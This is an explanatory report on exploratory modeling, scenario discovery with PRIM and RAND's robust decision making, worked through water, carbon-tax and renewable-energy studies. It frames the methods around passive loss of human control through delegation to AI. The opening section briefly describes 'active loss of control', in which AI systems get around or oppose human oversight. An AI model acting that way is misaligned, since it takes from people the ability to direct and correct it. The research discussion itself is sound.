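# Exploratory Modeling and Scenario Discovery under Deep Uncertainty

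## Deep uncertainty and the case for exploring instead of predicting

Exploratory modeling means running a computer simulation many times, often thousands, under different assumptions to learn which assumptions determine the outcome. Planners use it when nobody can make a forecast that others trust, such as a forecast of a dry region's water supply decades from now. Two other techniques build on it. In scenario discovery, an algorithm searches the runs in which a policy fails and describes the assumptions they share in a few simple rules. Robust decision making (RDM) is a procedure from the RAND Corporation, an American policy research institute, for finding policies that do acceptably well across many futures. Analysts have applied these methods to climate, energy, water and automation policy. The methods also suit the question of which conditions would leave people unable to take back decisions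 they had handed to AI systems, because nobody can attach agreed probabilities to those conditions.

### Delegation and passive loss of control

Delegation means handing tasks or decisions to AI systems; in a model, it is the share handed over. Loss of human control means people can no longer direct or correct outcomes that matter to them, which can happen without any AI system resisting. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) summarizes a distinction from the International AI Safety Report. In active loss of control, AI systems get around or oppose human oversight. In passive loss of control, people delegate important decisions because of competitive pressure or trust in the systems' judgment, and the decisions then become too complex or opaque for people to oversee or step in, in practice. The paper reviews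 19 experimental studies of active loss of control and none of passive loss, so its verdict of "weakly plausible" does not apply to the passive kind.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes the fullest argument that passive loss of control could happen to whole societies. It argues that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well at present because people deliberately steer them, by voting and by choosing what to buy, and because these systems need human labor and thought. A government that relies on taxes from its citizens, for example, has more reason to keep them educated and productive than one that relies on oil. If AI systems replace most human work, both people's ability to steer these systems and the systems' dependence on people weaken. Firms that insist on close human oversight lose ground to firms that don't, so delegation spreads even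 where nobody wants the end result. The effects also reinforce each other. Automated firms can spend their profits on lobbying, and a state that supports its citizens with AI revenue gains leverage over them. The result could be an effectively irreversible loss of human influence.

Kulveit and colleagues leave open research questions that include where the thresholds lie beyond which human influence is critically compromised. Their argument gives the direction of each effect but not its size. Size matters because it determines whether each round of a feedback loop is weaker than the last, so that the loop dies out, or stronger, so that it runs away. There is also no record from which to estimate the odds, because no society has yet done without human labor. Kulveit and colleagues quote the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who estimates a 50% chance that humanity gradually cedes control to AI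 in a way that ends in extinction, but anyone who rejects that figure has no data with which to correct it.

### From combat models to exploratory modeling

RAND's analysts ran into a similar difficulty with war. In the early 1980s, RAND was putting much effort into computer simulations of combat to inform decisions about weapons and strategy. Argentine forces landed on the Falkland Islands in April 1982, and a British task force sailed a few days later. Because everyone knew which forces would fight and there was time to run the models before they met, RAND's skeptics challenged the advocates of the simulations to predict the war. The advocates declined, saying the models were meant to provide insight, not predictions. The skeptics then wondered how useful insight could be from a model whose predictions nobody could trust.

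In *Exploratory Modeling and the Use of Simulation for Policy Analysis* (1992), Steven Bankes of RAND observed that some very large simulations, such as digital wind tunnels and the codes that simulate nuclear explosions, work superbly even though their programmers used primitive tools. These simulations work because experiments can check them. A model of a third world war can't be checked this way, because nobody can stage the war several times. Modelers who can't test their models tend to add detail, as if completeness could replace testing. Bankes illustrates the result with a mock history of a combat model that has several million lines of code and hundreds of thousands of inputs. It takes so much work to set up that its owners can run only a few cases. The model becomes too unwieldy to use, and work begins at once on its successor.

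In *Exploratory Modeling for Policy Analysis* (1993), Bankes introduced the lasting terms for this contrast, consolidative and exploratory modeling. A consolidative model combines the known facts into a stand-in for the real system. Using it this way is legitimate once tests have shown that it behaves like that system. When knowledge is incomplete, the modeler has to guess some of the details, and a run shows only how the world would behave if those guesses were correct. Exploratory modeling uses many such runs, with different guesses, to show which assumptions lead to which consequences. The two approaches differ in how a model is used, so the same program can serve for both.

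This partly answers the Falklands skeptics. A single run of an unvalidated model is poor evidence about what will happen, but it can refute the claim that a plan works under every assumption its supporters consider plausible, because one counterexample is enough. A conclusion that holds in all plausible versions of a model does not depend on knowing which version is right. However, there are infinitely many possible versions, and analysts can run only some of them. RAND's *Validation of exploratory modeling* (1994) therefore treats the choice of which models and cases to run as the central problem of the method. Analysts have to justify that choice because they cannot show that the model is true.

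### Deep uncertainty and the parts of a problem

Deep uncertainty, the condition that calls for exploratory modeling, exists when the parties to a decision do not know, or do not agree on, how actions lead to consequences or how likely different futures are. *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003), which took the term from a talk by the economist Kenneth Arrow on climate policy, also includes disagreement over how to value the outcomes. AI delegation meets all three criteria because people dispute the mechanisms, the odds, and how much prosperity would be worth giving up to keep human beings in charge.

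In this report, a future is one complete set of values for a model's uncertain inputs. A policy is a course of action being tested, often called a "strategy" in the RAND literature. An ensemble is the collection of runs in which each policy is tried in each future. The 2003 book uses "scenario" for one policy played out in one future, but in scenario discovery the word has come to mean a region of input values where some outcome of interest, usually failure, is common.

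RAND's researchers set up an analysis by sorting its elements into four categories, abbreviated XLRM. X stands for exogenous uncertainties, the factors outside the decision makers' control. L stands for policy levers, the actions they can take. R stands for the relationships that connect actions and uncertainties to results, usually expressed as a simulation model, and M for the measures of performance they use to judge those results.

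*Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) gives an example from water planning in Southern California. In 2005 the Inland Empire Utilities Agency, a wholesale supplier in a fast-growing region, drew up a long-range plan without considering climate change. RAND helped the agency re-examine the plan starting in 2007. The table lists the example's four parts beside an illustrative set for AI delegation.

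| | Inland Empire water plan | AI delegation |
|---|---|---|
| X, uncertainties | Future climate; cost of imported water; success of the recycling and groundwater programs | How fast human skills fade without practice; how hard competition pushes firms and states to delegate; what it costs to rebuild lost expertise |
| L, levers | Groundwater, recycling, storage and efficiency measures | Mandatory human decisions in critical matters; taxes on AI revenue that pay for human participation; regular practice without AI |
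| R, relationships | A simulation of the region's water supply and demand | Equations linking the share delegated to human skill, and skill to the ability to take decisions back |
| M, measures | Cost of supply plus cost of shortages | Economic output; share of delegated decisions that people could resume within a set time |

The last row is the hardest to fill in for AI. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking measures such as the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems make and the amount of AI spending that no person supervises. They also describe a possible economy in which output booms and people stay rich but gradually lose influence, which an analyst who measured only output would score as a success.

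### Sampling the futures

The analyst then gives each uncertain input a range instead of a best estimate and chooses a set of futures from within those ranges. Trying every combination is rarely possible, because ten inputs with ten values each already make ten billion futures.

Latin hypercube sampling is a common way around this. For 200 futures, the analyst divides the range of each input into 200 slices (of equal width, if there is no reason to favor some values over others), draws one value from every slice, and matches the values across inputs at random. Each input covers its whole range evenly, however many inputs there are. Helton and Davis (2001), in *Illustration of Sampling-Based Methods for Uncertainty and Sensitivity Analysis*, compared repeated Latin hypercube samples with purely random ones on a series of test problems and found that the Latin hypercube results tended to be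 more stable. The coverage is even for each input separately, but not for combinations of inputs. Ten inputs have 1,024 combinations of "high" and "low", so 200 futures must miss most of them, and the analyst can miss a small region where failures occur.

Modelers more often change one input at a time and hold the rest at their central values, which leaves far larger gaps. According to Saltelli (2016), this leaves 99.75% of the possible combinations unexplored when there are ten inputs. If the possible futures form a cube with the best estimate at its center, runs that change a single input all lie on the lines through the center parallel to the edges, and hence within the largest ball that fits inside the cube. In two dimensions that ball is a circle, which fills 79% of the square. In three dimensions it fills 52% of the cube, and in ten dimensions only 0.25%. The runs cover even less than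 this because they never leave the lines.

Extreme combinations of inputs matter because inputs interact. RAND ran the Inland Empire water agency's plan in 200 futures. In about 120 of them, the total cost was at least 20% above the best estimate, which the agency counted as failure. Three of the six uncertain factors accounted for the failures: a fall of 10% or more in precipitation, a drop of 3% or more in the rain that seeps down to the aquifers, and a larger effect of climate on imported water than the agency expected. The plan failed only when all three occurred together. An analyst who varied one factor at a time from the agency's best estimate would have judged the plan sound. Delegation could easily behave the same way. Rapid loss of skill does little harm when people delegate little, and heavy delegation may do little harm as long as people keep their skills.

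How often a policy fails in an ensemble depends on the ranges and on how the analyst spread the futures within them, so the 120 failures do not imply a 60% chance of failure. Lempert, Popper and Bankes advise erring towards wide ranges, because an analyst can remove an implausible future later but cannot learn how a policy performs in one that was never included. Ranges can also be too wide, though, since an ensemble that includes everything imaginable supports no conclusion.

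### The five steps of robust decision making

RDM combines these pieces into a five-step procedure. In the first step, called framing, the parties to the decision and their analysts fill in the four letters together. In the second, the analysts run the proposed policies through the whole set of futures. In the third, they look for what distinguishes the futures in which a policy fails, commonly with an algorithm such as PRIM (the Patient Rule Induction Method). The Inland Empire's three conditions are an example of what this step finds. The fourth step sets out the trade-offs between the policies. In the fifth, the participants use what they have learned to devise better policies, which go through the same tests. People often return to an earlier step, and may even redefine the problem halfway through.

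The new policies in the Inland Empire were adaptive, combining first steps with signposts to watch and further steps to take if a signpost appeared. Every five years the agency would compare projected supply with projected demand and act if the gap passed a preset threshold. Adding this rule to the existing plan, without changing its early investments, cut the failures from nearly 120 to about 30. Adopting every available improvement at once removed almost all the failures but would have been the hardest option to carry out. The agency settled on the adaptive plan with extra recycling and storage, which failed in 25 futures. These counts come from RAND's model and don't measure what the agency later paid for its water.

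Conventional decision analysis follows an "agree on assumptions" approach, in which the parties first agree on how likely the various futures are and the analyst then calculates the best policy. The process stalls if they cannot agree, and if they agree on the wrong odds, they may confidently choose a policy that fails. RDM reverses the order with an "agree on decisions" approach, which starts from the policies and works back to the assumptions under which each would be good or bad.

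The 2007 debate that led Congress to renew a federal guarantee for terrorism insurance shows what exploring instead of predicting can achieve. Members wanted to know whether the program would cost taxpayers money. The Congressional Budget Office and the Treasury estimated that it would, but they had assumed that, without the program, a future Congress would pay nothing to uninsured owners after a large attack. RAND's analysts varied 17 inputs over thousands of runs and found that two mattered most: the likelihood of an attack causing losses above $40 billion, and the share of uninsured losses that Congress would choose to cover. At almost any share above zero, the program saved money. Members did not have to agree on what a future Congress would do to see that the official estimate depended on one extreme assumption.

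The insurance case was favorable because one option performed best over most of the map. When each policy fails over a large region of its own, analysts still have to judge how likely those regions are, although RDM narrows that judgment to a few conditions.

### Regret

Comparing policies across futures also needs a common yardstick, because some futures are bad for everyone. A policy that does poorly in a severe drought may still be the best that anybody could have chosen. RDM analysts therefore often measure regret, which is how much worse a policy does in a given future than the best available policy would have done there. Lempert and colleagues adapted the measure in their 2003 book from the statistician L. J. Savage. For a policy p in a future f, and with q running over all the policies under comparison:

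Regret(p, f) = max over q of Performance(q, f) − Performance(p, f)

Suppose an organization is choosing among three policies, and its staff's skills will either last or fade once AI systems take over the work. The scores below are invented, and higher is better.

| Policy | Score if skills last | Score if skills fade | Regret if skills last | Regret if skills fade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delegate everything | 100 | 10 | 0 | 40 |
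| Delegate half, keep staff in practice | 80 | 45 | 20 | 5 |
| Delegate nothing | 50 | 50 | 50 | 0 |

Delegating half is not the best choice in either future, but its regret never exceeds 20, while each of the other policies risks a regret of 40 or more. That makes it the robust policy of the three on most definitions, although analysts use several, which can rank policies differently. Some analysts divide regret by the best attainable score, reasoning that a shortfall of $100 matters more when the best result is $200 than when it is $1,000,000. Delegating half then has a relative regret of 20% if skills last and 10% if they fade.

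A policy's regret depends on which other policies it is compared with. Suppose a fourth option delegates everything until tests show that skills are slipping, then cuts back, and that it scores 70 if skills fade. Adding this option raises the regret of delegating half in that future from 5 to 25, although the policy of delegating half has not changed. The measure has a more serious problem when human control is at stake, because if every available policy leaves people unable to take decisions back, all of them can have a regret near zero. An analysis of delegation therefore also needs an absolute limit, like the one the water agency set on cost, so that a policy fails if human control falls below a set level, however the alternatives perform.

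## Carbon taxes and technology subsidies: a complete robust decision making study

In the late 1990s the Clinton administration planned to meet American commitments under the Kyoto climate treaty first with voluntary measures and tax credits for energy-efficient technology, and later with emissions trading. Economic theory gave reasons to doubt the tax credits. A carbon tax at the right level already charges emitters for the harm they cause. If a firm that pays the tax still prefers a coal plant to a solar plant, the solar plant is not yet worth its cost, and subsidizing it wastes money. Robalino and Lempert (2000), in *Carrots and sticks for new technology*, asked when this reasoning fails, and so when a government should add a technology subsidy to a carbon tax.

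A carbon tax alone can fail because the first users of a technology benefit everyone who adopts it later. Their purchases help bring the price down, and their experience shows others whether the technology works. Nobody pays them for these benefits, so too few people buy early, and a good technology may spread slowly or not at all. Economists call this a coordination failure. A subsidy that overcomes it could be worth more than it costs. In 2000 nobody knew how large these benefits were for low-emission energy, and the parties to the climate debate held very different views about them.

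### Policies that adjust over time

The two instruments give four possible policies: no action, taxes only, subsidies only, and both together. Robalino and Lempert wrote the tax and the subsidy as rules that respond to events, so each is an adaptive policy.

The tax starts at $100 per ton of carbon, or about $27 per ton of carbon dioxide, and rises by 5% a year. The rule limits the tax if it comes to cost more than the damage from the emissions. If the world economy stops growing, the tax drops to $100 and starts rising again, to represent the political pressure a recession would bring. The subsidy pays 40% of the cost of low-emission technology. It ends permanently once that technology holds more than half of the market, or if its share is still below 20% after 15 years.

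The researchers set these numbers by looking for the best tax and the best subsidy in a single future, where every input has its average value. The combined policy uses both rules at once. Early checks suggested that this shortcut made little difference to the results. Still, the comparison included only one version of the tax, which matters because a policy's regret depends on which other policies it is compared with.

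### The agent-based model

An agent-based model simulates many separate decision makers and adds up what they do. The agents here are producers who need energy, some in the rich countries of the OECD and some in the rest of the world. In each period, a producer chooses one of three energy technologies and then decides how much energy to use. The table gives each technology's initial cost per gigajoule of energy. The last two columns apply the opening tax and subsidy to the study's cost and emission figures.

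| Technology | Carbon per gigajoule | Cost with no policy | Cost with tax | Cost with tax and subsidy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High emissions, such as coal | 38 kg | $9.00 | $12.80 | $12.80 |
| Medium emissions, such as natural gas | 23 kg | $8.00 | $10.30 | $10.30 |
| Low emissions, such as renewables or new nuclear | 1 kg | $19.00 | $19.10 | $11.50 |

At first the tax mostly favors gas over coal and leaves the low-emission option far too expensive for most buyers. With the subsidy, that option costs less than coal and only a little more than gas.

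Cost is only part of a producer's choice. Producers pick the technology with the highest expected utility, which the model calculates roughly as follows:

Utility = Performance^α × Cost^(α − 1) − λ × (uncertainty about performance and cost)

The exponent α sets how much weight a producer gives performance relative to cost, and usually lies between 0 (only cost counts) and 1 (only performance counts). The coefficient λ is the producer's risk aversion. Both vary among producers, as does the performance each gets from the same equipment. For example, intermittent power that works without a grid may suit a remote site better than a factory in a city.

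Two feedbacks connect the producers. One works through price. The cost of a technology falls with N, the number of units that producers have adopted so far:

Cost(N) = Cost of the first unit × N^(−β)

Every doubling of N cuts the cost by about 13% if β is 0.2 and leaves it unchanged if β is zero. In the other feedback, producers ask a random sample of other producers about the technologies they have used and revise their own expectations, giving less weight to reports from producers unlike themselves. A few bad early reports can therefore stall a technology that would have served most people well. In models of AI delegation, people also hand over tasks because others already have, in response to social pressure.

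The producers' choices feed into a very simple model of the world economy. Growth slows when energy becomes more expensive, when the government finances a subsidy, and when carbon dioxide builds up in the atmosphere.

### Screening out implausible futures

The model has more than 40 parameters. Robalino and Lempert fixed some, such as underlying growth of 2% a year in the OECD and 4% elsewhere, and gave the rest ranges. The remaining 15 or so dimensions of uncertainty included the rate at which costs fall, the variety of producers' preferences, the number of others that each producer consults, the lifetime of equipment (5 to 40 years), the penalty for scrapping it early, and the severity of climate damage.

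Many combinations of these inputs produce futures that contradict what people already know, so the researchers kept only those that passed three tests. First, the model had to reproduce the market shares of the three technologies in 1995. Second, it had to reproduce the emissions and energy use of the time. Third, no technology could go from 1% to 50% of the market in under 20 years. Even a 20-year rise was faster than energy technologies had spread historically.

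They used a genetic algorithm, which keeps the best candidates from each round and recombines them to make the next, to search for combinations that passed the tests. It found 1,611. The tests ruled out worlds where producers hardly differed and were nearly certain about new technologies, because such worlds could not match the 1995 market. The tests also ruled out worlds that combined very fast learning with very steep falls in cost.

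The screen constrained the share of low-emission technologies fairly tightly, to between 0 and 9% of the 1995 market in the futures that passed. But the share of high-emission technologies averaged 70% and ranged from 0 to 100%, so the screen did little to constrain the split between coal and gas.

The 1,611 futures diverged widely after 1995. Over the 21st century, annual emissions ranged from about 1 billion tons of carbon to more than 30 billion, and the low-emission share of the market in 2045 ranged from zero to 100 percent. Robalino and Lempert argue that a better model would not narrow these ranges. Unless history is completely deterministic, even a perfect model would have to generate many possible pasts, only one of which happened, and its projections of the future would also vary widely.

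### When the combined policy wins

Of the four policies, no action and subsidies alone did consistently worse than the other two. The study therefore ruled them out early and compared the tax alone with the tax plus a subsidy.

Comparing these over 15 dimensions would have produced results that nobody could read. The researchers therefore used a regression on the 1,611 futures to find the inputs that best explained whether low-emission technology would pass 20% of the market by 2045. They chose four:

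- how fast its cost falls as more producers adopt it
- how many others each producer consults
- how much producers dislike risk
- how much their preferences vary

They added the severity of climate damage as a fifth input, ran the policies on a grid of values for all five, and held everything else at its average. They calculated regret from the present value of world output between 1995 and 2045, which leaves out the effects of climate damage and cheap clean energy after 2045.

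The tax alone had lower regret than the combined policy in the corner of the grid that standard economics describes, where producers are alike, costs do not fall with use, and nobody learns from anybody else. Elsewhere, the combined policy generally had lower regret. Choosing the worse policy led to large regret when that was the tax alone, but fairly small regret when it was the combined policy.

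In the part of the grid with moderate values for cost reduction, learning and climate damage, the tax alone is better if all producers have the same preferences. As preferences become more varied, the combined policy soon does better, because some producers are keen enough to buy early if the price falls a little. The subsidy gives them that reduction, whereas a tax raises costs for everyone, including producers who would never switch. Beyond a certain level, more variety doesn't change the gap between the two policies.

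The tax is the better choice when producers are moderately risk averse, but the subsidy can be worthwhile when their risk aversion is low or high. When it is low, the technology would spread anyway, and the subsidy speeds this up at very low cost. When it is high, bad reports from a few users can delay adoption for years, so even a more expensive subsidy can be worth paying to get adoption started.

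A single run with every input at its best estimate would have identified one best policy without showing where the choice changes. It would also have missed the effect of chance, since two runs with identical inputs can end differently depending on who happens to try a technology first and whom they talk to. Outside the corner where the tax alone performs best, the combined policy made output less variable as well as higher on average, because a larger pool of early users gives everyone better information. Many economic models represent all producers by one average producer. In such a model, increasing the variety of preferences while keeping the average the same changes nothing, but here it can reverse the choice of policy because producers influence one another.

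In *Combining the Carrot and the Stick*, Lempert, Bernstein and Robalino summarized the result for a general audience as three conditions. Policymakers must have at least modest expectations that new technology will make future emission cuts much cheaper. Some buyers must be more willing than others to adopt it. And early adoption must bring broad benefits to society beyond those to the adopters themselves. They thought all three conditions probably hold in practice, and they presented subsidies as a complement to a carbon price, not a replacement.

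### How the choice depends on the odds

A government still has to decide how likely these conditions are. Lempert and Schlesinger (2000), in *Robust Strategies for Abating Climate Change*, object to settling the probabilities first, because parties to a dispute will choose whichever ones support the policy they already want. Robalino and Lempert instead asked which probabilities would justify each policy.

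They first merged the four diffusion inputs into one index with six levels, from level 0, where all four are at their minimum, to level 5, where all are at their maximum. They called level 0 the classical world, gave it some probability, and divided the remainder equally among the other five levels. They treated climate damage in the same way, with "low" damage meaning that doubling carbon dioxide from its pre-industrial level costs 0.3% of world output. For each pair of probabilities, they calculated the expected output under both policies and marked the better policy on a chart.

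The combined policy occupied most of the chart. By the researchers' estimate, a decision maker needs to give odds of only about 1 to 2, or one chance in three, that the benefits of early adoption are important in order to prefer it. The arithmetic behind such a threshold is simple if climate damage is held fixed. Call the probability of a non-classical world p, the advantage of the tax alone in the classical world A, and the average advantage of the combined policy elsewhere B. The combined policy is the better bet when

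p × B > (1 − p) × A, or equivalently p > A / (A + B)

A threshold of one third means that B is about twice A. Two officials who put the probability at 40% and 90% would choose the same policy, so they do not need to settle their disagreement. Only someone who puts it below one third has reason to prefer the tax alone.

The chart depends on some choices that are easy to miss. The index raises all four inputs together, so it includes no world where costs fall quickly but producers are all alike. It treats more risk aversion as a step away from the classical world, although the effect of risk aversion reverses in the middle of its range. Dividing the probability equally among five levels is also a judgment about likelihood. Someone who expected early adoption to have real but small benefits would need a different chart.

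The best evidence on whether real conditions justify the subsidy concerns falling costs. If producers are varied and averse to risk, a β of about 0.1 is enough to justify it, one sixth of the value other researchers had estimated for natural gas turbines. The study's levels of risk aversion are in line with models of health insurance demand. The assumption about learning has much weaker support. If producers consult about 1% of the others in each period, they become certain about a technology within five to seven years. Robalino and Lempert thought real buyers would probably not take longer, but they had no data.

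### Searching for exceptions

All these comparisons varied only five inputs. To test the conclusion more widely, the researchers used a genetic algorithm to search the full range of inputs for futures in which the tax alone did better. Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2015) recall in *A New Decision Science for Complex Systems* that this search ran while the paper was being written, and they offer the whole sequence of analyses as a template for drawing policy conclusions from exploratory models. Searching for failures is a harder test than a random sample of the same size, although it cannot prove that none were missed.

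The algorithm examined roughly 5,000 points and found exceptions. Most fitted the existing account, because they were worlds with no learning, or with little learning and identical producers. In a new kind of exception, the tax alone was also better when the price of energy had no effect on economic growth. In that case cheaper energy adds nothing directly to output in the model, while the economy still bears the cost of the subsidy. At some points, usually where producers could switch technologies cheaply, the results varied so much from run to run that the researchers could not tell which policy was better.

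### The objection that nobody could validate the model

The study's main weakness is that nobody could check the model's predictions. A model with this many adjustable parameters can match the market of 1995 and still be wrong about how technologies spread. Robalino and Lempert accept this, and say there is no reason to believe that their model, or any other, accurately estimates how likely different climate futures are. They reply that their argument doesn't depend on such estimates. In their view, nobody knows whether a cheap clean technology will appear, but if one does, it will spread according to certain economic rules, and researchers can use a model to work out the consequences of those rules under many different assumptions. They therefore conclude only that the subsidy is worth adding if early adoption has large enough benefits for others.

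The study tried many values for its inputs, which answers the objection that they are guesses. It answers doubts about the equations less well, because those stayed the same in every run and in the search for exceptions. The researchers say that random sampling poorly represents how firms learn about technology. Real firms have networks of suppliers, partners and rivals, which spread information more efficiently and so reduce coordination failures. Adding such networks to the model might well weaken the case for a subsidy. The equation for climate damage also mattered. An earlier version of the model tied damage to each year's emissions instead of the total built up in the atmosphere, and its results were less favorable to the combined policy.

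Lawrence Goulder and Stephen Schneider had reached a similar conclusion with a different kind of model, a general equilibrium model of the American economy, which calculates how prices balance supply and demand across all markets at once. They found that a subsidy should accompany the tax only when some of the benefits spill over to others, in their case the benefits of research and development. This agreement makes the general condition more believable, but it does not test the threshold of one in three, which comes only from Robalino and Lempert's model. Robalino and Lempert claimed to offer only general guidance, and left open whether the subsidies that governments were offering at the time were too large, too small or of the wrong type.

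The model also assumes that governments will follow the rules for decades, raising the tax on schedule and ending the subsidy when it fails. Lempert and colleagues describe a later RAND study that examined part of this problem by simulating firms that lobby the government over the carbon price. It was based on the idea that reforms last when they create groups with an interest in defending them, as Social Security did with retirees. The analysts compared nine designs for a carbon price in 6,000 futures and repeated each case 50 times, for 2.7 million runs. Exempting established firms made little difference, but passing money from high emitters to low emitters sometimes raised the rate of decarbonization substantially, by about one percentage point over decades.

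## Finding where a policy fails: PRIM and the renewable energy study

Robalino and Lempert compared policies using a regression and a grid. This approach takes a lot of judgment and becomes impractical when a model has many inputs and nobody knows which of them interact. Scenario discovery uses an algorithm to search for a region of input values that contains many of the failing runs and few other runs.

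Groves and Lempert (2007) proposed the idea in *A New Analytic Method for Finding Policy-Relevant Scenarios*, a study of water management in California. They wanted a better way to choose scenarios than the more common method, which began at RAND in the 1960s and which many people now associate with the oil company Shell. Planners using that method list the forces that could affect a decision, select the two that seem most important and most uncertain, and write a story about each of the four combinations.

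*Scenarios that illuminate vulnerabilities and robust responses* (Lempert, 2012) reviews the problems with this method. The method can work well for a small group that knows the scenario writers, but in a public dispute, people who dislike the implications can call the choice of forces arbitrary or biased. In one government exercise, the participants split into three groups that interpreted the same forces in contradictory ways and published separate reports. Planners also tend to leave out surprises. In 1999 a US commission that warned of a terrorist attack on the scale of 9/11 surveyed 20 scenario studies of national security, and all 20 extrapolated from current concerns.

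Groves and Lempert reversed the order by running a simulation many times first, then using statistics to pick out the cases that mattered most to the decision. Benjamin Bryant and Robert Lempert developed this into a fuller procedure in *Thinking inside the box* (2010) and tried it on a proposed renewable energy requirement for the United States.

### The renewable energy requirement

Bryant and Lempert wanted to know when a policy requiring the United States to get 25% of its electricity and motor fuel from renewable sources by 2025 would become too expensive. *Impacts on U.S. Energy Expenditures and Greenhouse-Gas Emissions of Increasing Renewable-Energy Use* (Toman, Griffin and Lempert, 2008) had already used the same simulation to compare the requirement with a government projection for 2025. According to RAND's summary, meeting the target with little effect on spending would take significant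 progress in both renewable technology and the production of biomass, plant material used to make fuel. This left open how much progress would be enough, and whether progress in one area could make up for a lack of it in the other.

Bryant and Lempert varied nine inputs, most of which concern the biofuels that would replace gasoline. Kwakkel and Jaxa-Rozen (2016) list the inputs and their ranges in *Improving scenario discovery for handling heterogeneous uncertainties and multinomial classified outcomes*.

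| Input | Range |
|---|---|
| Supply of low-cost biomass | 450 to 1,000 million tons |
| Price of further biomass (the "backstop price") | $90 to $200 per ton |
| Cost of producing biofuel | $67 to $134 per unit |
| Biofuel yield | 80 to 100 gallons per ton of biomass |
| Electricity made as a by-product | 0 to 2 kilowatt-hours per gallon |
| Distribution of the biomass supply | 0 to 1 |
| Elasticity of oil supply | 0.2 to 0.6 |
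| Shift in the oil supply curve | −10% to +10% |
| Elasticity of demand for transportation | −0.8 to −0.2 |

Elasticity measures how strongly supply or demand responds to price. A 10% rise in price reduces demand by about 2% if the elasticity of demand is −0.2, and by about 8% if it is −0.8.

The researchers drew 882 futures from these ranges by Latin hypercube sampling and ran the model for each. They counted a run as a failure if the requirement led to unacceptably high economic costs. That happened in 89 runs, or about one in ten.

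### How PRIM finds a box

To describe the 89 failures, Bryant and Lempert used PRIM, which the statisticians Jerome Friedman and Nicholas Fisher had published in 1999. It is still the predominant algorithm for scenario discovery, according to ter Horst, Steinmann and Kwakkel (2026), in *Evaluating rule induction algorithms for scenario discovery*, although analysts also use others. PRIM produces a box, a region with a lower and an upper limit on each of a few inputs. Two measures show how well a box describes the failures:

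Coverage = failing runs inside the box / all failing runs

Density = failing runs inside the box / all runs inside the box

The lecture *Scenario discovery* (2025) likens them to recall and precision, the measures that machine learning researchers use to judge a classifier.

The search starts with a box that contains the whole input space, so coverage is 100% and density equals the overall failure rate. PRIM then shrinks the box by peeling, which means cutting a thin slice off one edge at a time. A continuous input has an edge at each end of its range, so nine inputs give 18 possible slices. At each step, PRIM calculates the density that would remain after each possible cut and makes the cut that leaves the highest density.

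Suppose 20 of 100 runs fail and each slice contains 10 runs. Removing a slice with no failures leaves 20 failures in 90 runs, so density rises from 20% to 22% and coverage stays at 100%. Removing a slice with two failures leaves 18 failures in 90 runs, so density stays at 20% and coverage falls to 90%. PRIM therefore removes the slice with no failures. After more peels, the box might contain 40 runs, of which 16 fail. Its density is then 40%, twice the starting figure, and its coverage is 80%.

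PRIM is called "patient" because it removes only a thin slice of the runs at a time. Bryant and Lempert removed about 10% of the remaining runs with each cut, which leaves about 11% of the runs in the box after 21 cuts. An algorithm that halved the data each time would reach a similar size in three cuts, and one bad early cut would do much more damage.

Even a patient search can make a cut that becomes unnecessary once other inputs are also limited. After peeling, PRIM therefore has a pasting step, which checks whether putting a thin slice back at any edge would improve the box. If four runs just outside the 40-run box include two failures, adding them gives 18 failures in 44 runs. Density rises slightly, to 41%, and coverage rises from 80% to 90%.

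Inputs that come in categories complicate the choice of slice. A model might have an input for which of three economic growth paths the country follows. PRIM can't cut a thin slice off such an input and has to remove a whole category. Suppose one category contains 40 of the 100 runs and four of the 20 failures. Removing it leaves 16 failures in 60 runs, a density of 27%, which beats the 22% from the thin slice. But it also throws away 40 runs and a fifth of the failures in a single step. Kwakkel and Jaxa-Rozen tested a rule that Friedman and Fisher had suggested for this situation:

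Score of a slice = (density after the cut − density before) / number of runs removed

The category now scores 0.17 percentage points per run and the thin slice 0.22, so PRIM takes the thin slice. The rule made almost no difference to the renewable energy data, where every input is continuous. But it led to boxes with better coverage and density in 20,000 runs of a European energy system model with 46 uncertain inputs, several of them categories.

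### Choosing a box

Peeling produces a series of boxes, and the analyst has to choose one. EMA Workbench's *Performing Scenario Discovery in Python*, a tutorial for exploratory modeling software, repeats the search on Bryant and Lempert's data. Its numbers differ slightly from theirs because the two programs handle some details differently, but the conclusions are the same. The table shows the start and end of the series, along with the box that the tutorial selects by following Bryant and Lempert.

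| Box | Runs | Failing runs | Coverage | Density | Inputs with limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole input space | 882 | 89 | 100% | 10% | 0 |
| Selected box | 87 | 67 | 75% | 77% | 4 |
| Last box | 45 | 45 | 51% | 100% | 6 |

Every run in the last box fails, but the box misses almost half of the failures and needs limits on six inputs. The selected box is somewhat less dense, but it is simpler and includes 22 more failures.

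Lempert illustrates what an analyst gains and loses along such a series, using a study of what it would cost the American economy to stabilize greenhouse gases at 550 parts per million. The analysts ran a model with 384 combinations of assumptions about eight groups of energy technology and looked for the combinations that made the target very expensive.

| Technologies that fail to improve enough | Density | Coverage |
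|---|---|---|
| Carbon capture and storage | 40% | 100% |
| Carbon capture and storage; transportation | 65% | 81% |
| Carbon capture and storage; transportation; buildings | 94% | 58% |

The condition in the first row has 100% coverage, so it is necessary for failure in this ensemble. The target never became very expensive without it. The condition is far from sufficient, since costs were high in only 40% of the runs that met it. The three conditions in the last row are nearly sufficient together, but 42% of the failures happened when at least one of them was absent. Lempert presents the middle row as the scenario, with the simple message that costs could be unacceptable unless both carbon capture and transportation technology improve.

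The best balance depends on how the analyst will use the box. Someone who wants a short list of warning signs may prefer high density, so that few warnings are false. Someone guarding against irreversible harm, such as a permanent loss of human control, has reason to prefer high coverage and accept more false alarms.

The third aim is interpretability, which means that decision makers can understand and use the box. Bryant (2009), in *Supporting Robust Decisions with Classification and Data-Mining Algorithms*, treats a description as more interpretable if it has fewer boxes and limits fewer inputs. He adds that the three aims usually conflict and that there is no all-purpose formula for combining them, so his software shows the analyst many candidate boxes instead of choosing one. Counting limits is a crude measure, because three limits on familiar quantities may be easier to grasp than one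 limit on an obscure index. Parker, Srinivasan and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating simulation-derived scenarios for effective decision support*, went beyond counting and evaluated the results of scenario discovery through behavioral experiments and interviews with decision makers.

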